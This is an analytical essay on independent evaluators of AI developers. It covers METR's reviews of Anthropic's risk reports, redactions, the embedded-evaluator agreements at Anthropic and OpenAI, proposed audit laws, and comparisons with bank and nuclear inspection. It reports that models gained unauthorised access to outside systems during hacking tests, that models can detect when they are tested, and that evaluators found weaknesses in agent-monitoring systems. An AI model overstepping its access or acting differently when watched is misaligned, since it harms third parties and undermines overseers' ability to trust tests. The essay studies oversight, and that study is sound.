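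METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. METR fully accepted the first of Anthropic's three claims and mostly accepted the other two. It thought Anthropic had not made clear which tasks the second claim covered and might therefore be too confident in its monitoring. Anthropic had also cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited ability, but METR dismissed this evidence because a capable model can still be easy to trick.

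In its review, METR also checked whether Anthropic had good reason for its redactions, which readers of the redacted document can't judge for themselves. Anthropic had removed, for example, details of how it filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions, judged the cuts reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text.

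An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had corrected many of the problems before publication, so the public got a better report but could not see how weak the report's earlier draft was. In 2026 METR began to publish two reviews of a report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised text.

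### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. It said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no developer has when deciding whether to release a model.

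METR's harshest review, in May, was of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, relying partly on an internal survey about how staff used the models. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

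The February report contained no marked redactions, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, as METR (2026) noted in its updated review. Without redaction marks to show that something is missing, readers may assume that the published evidence is complete.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the company was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that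 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty around it. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission. The number matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March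 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty.

The public cannot check that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the missing passages. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

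In 2025, Anthropic cut relatively little from a report on a model with limited abilities. A year later, METR's finding was much more important, and Anthropic withheld much more of the evidence. This may become the usual pattern, since information about how fast a developer is progressing is also useful to its rivals.

### What companies find when they prepare for evaluators

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*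 (2026).

Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because an outsider's request for the records forced somebody to work out what records there were. A request for a summary would probably not have had the same effect.

Evaluators have also tested safeguards that the public knows only from descriptions. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which evaluators looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new ones at both companies. Either company could truthfully have written in a system card that it monitored its agents, but readers could not have discovered these weaknesses from that statement.

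### The agreements of late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use.

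In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Six staff, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
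| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
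| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic's terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the August report, was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though it did not do so. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto under the new arrangement. Anthropic still has wide power to redact. It could cut any non-public information from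 METR's November assessment, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publicly report what OpenAI refuses. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

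The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found that such a model was deceptive, the board committee would know, but Transluce could not publish the finding. Transluce also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's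 internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right based on the published terms. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to what its chief executive promised, but readers of METR's first large assessment still could not see most of the important evidence.

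### Who pays, and who can end it

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR has its own funding, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the rule that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's other large arrangement fits the spirit of that rule less well. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would fund the work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither yet exists. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest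 deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. A billion dollars over five years is a small part of Accenture's revenue of around $70 billion a year, but the partners who run the project presumably want to keep the work.

All these arrangements are voluntary. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end after a fixed time unless OpenAI agrees to continue, and Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Fear of bad press gives evaluators some protection against abrupt expulsion, but a company could attract much less attention by answering requests slowly or not renewing a contract.

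### Checks that companies cannot simply cancel

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits every year, a real advance on California's SB 53 because the developer no longer decides whether to have one. But an annual audit is a poor way to catch a fast-moving problem. If Tarn's auditor comes every March and an agent escapes in April, the auditor may not look into it for 11 months. And if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, Gallagher's objection applies, since Tarn could pass by promising very little.

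The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed with President Trump in September 2026, covers the whole country but is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. The words "or evaluators" also allow very different kinds of work. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping this pledge, but Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

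California may go furthest. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that in December 2026 legislators there proposed the Assure Act, which would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The act would require what Anthropic and OpenAI now do voluntarily. Its effect would depend on who chose and paid the auditors, and whether they reported to the state or only to the company.

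### What bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are a useful standard for continuous monitoring because they work on site for long periods and do not rely on what the company chooses to report.

Nuclear and bank regulators have the staff to check work on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, and teams of examiners work year-round at the largest banks. Their agencies have thousands of employees and can send a specialist when on-site staff find something odd. METR has six people at Anthropic. If each of them read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would take more than 600 years. Even the 9.2 million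 flagged by the first stage of the search would take almost 13. Evaluators therefore have to sample or use AI to read for them, and they depend on the company for a complete set of records.

Inspectors also have a legal right of entry. A nuclear plant must let resident inspectors move around as freely as its own employees, and a bank examiner can require the bank's officers to answer questions under oath. METR and OpenAI's assessors have only the access that their agreements give them. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce can complain to the board committee and tell the public, but it cannot force OpenAI to comply.

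Anyone with this much access also becomes a target for spies, so some screening is necessary. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security and conflicts of interest, and it could in principle use that power to keep out a difficult critic. A government screens its own inspectors and requires a security clearance for those who handle classified material. A government clearance for outside evaluators would protect the developer's secrets without letting the developer choose who inspects it.

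The largest difference is the power to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down, and bank regulators can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its executives. An evaluator inside an AI company can only report what it finds. The European AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but it has no inspectors stationed in the companies' offices.

Supervision can fail even with all four advantages. Supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The public learned of those warnings only after the collapse, because American law keeps bank examinations confidential. METR's published reviews are more useful to outsiders in this respect, even with most of the evidence blacked out.

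The six people involved at Anthropic have daily access similar to a resident inspector's, but almost no means of insisting on an answer or a remedy. OpenAI's pilots are less like resident inspection and closer to a long audit, since they are narrower and end within months.

### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because the two are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

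METR's reviews are some evidence against this charge. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that a report failed to support its conclusion, or that models might already have crossed a warning threshold. But the reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026 all agreed that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, or a friendly reviewer could have criticised the details while accepting the conclusion. Readers who cannot see the evidence have little basis for deciding between these explanations. Evaluators' independence will be properly tested when one of them thinks the risk is high and the company disagrees.

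It would help if the companies did not choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz examined that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A choice of evaluators means little, though, while so few organisations can do the work. METR examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo, now at OpenAI, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google. If each of the six companies that promised to hire auditors took a team of six, as Anthropic did from METR, they would need 36 people, as many as the press reported in the AI Office unit that enforces Europe's rules. Developers also compete for the same experts. Large consulting firms could supply staff faster, but Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators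 need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). A law that required embedded auditors everywhere next year might fill the posts with people who do not know what to look for.

An evaluator with only two or three possible developers to examine has a strong reason to stay on good terms with all of them, which weakens its independence. The scarcity of evaluators does give it some power, because a company may find nobody to replace an evaluator that resigns in protest.

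### Why evaluators still need public documents

METR's work suggests that evaluators need system cards and risk reports even when they have access to internal records. METR could call Anthropic's August wording misleadingly precise because Anthropic had published a number, and it could ask whether models had crossed an early warning threshold because Anthropic had set one. If Anthropic had written only that AI was "helping" its research, METR could have reported its own estimate but could not have shown that the public account differed from the private one.

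A stated standard also makes the evaluator's work easier to judge. When METR wrote in May that the survey did not support the conclusion, readers could look up the conclusion and the argument for it in Anthropic's report. Apollo will assess four stated claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Readers can then compare Apollo's findings with each claim and see which claims it could not assess.

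The danger is that reviewers will check only whether a developer meets the standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required an outside reviewer to check only whether the company had followed its procedures. METR's reviews are more valuable because METR also asked whether the reasoning was sound and recommended evidence that Anthropic had not thought to include. An audit law that required only a certificate of compliance would lose these benefits and give developers another reason to write frameworks that are easy to satisfy.
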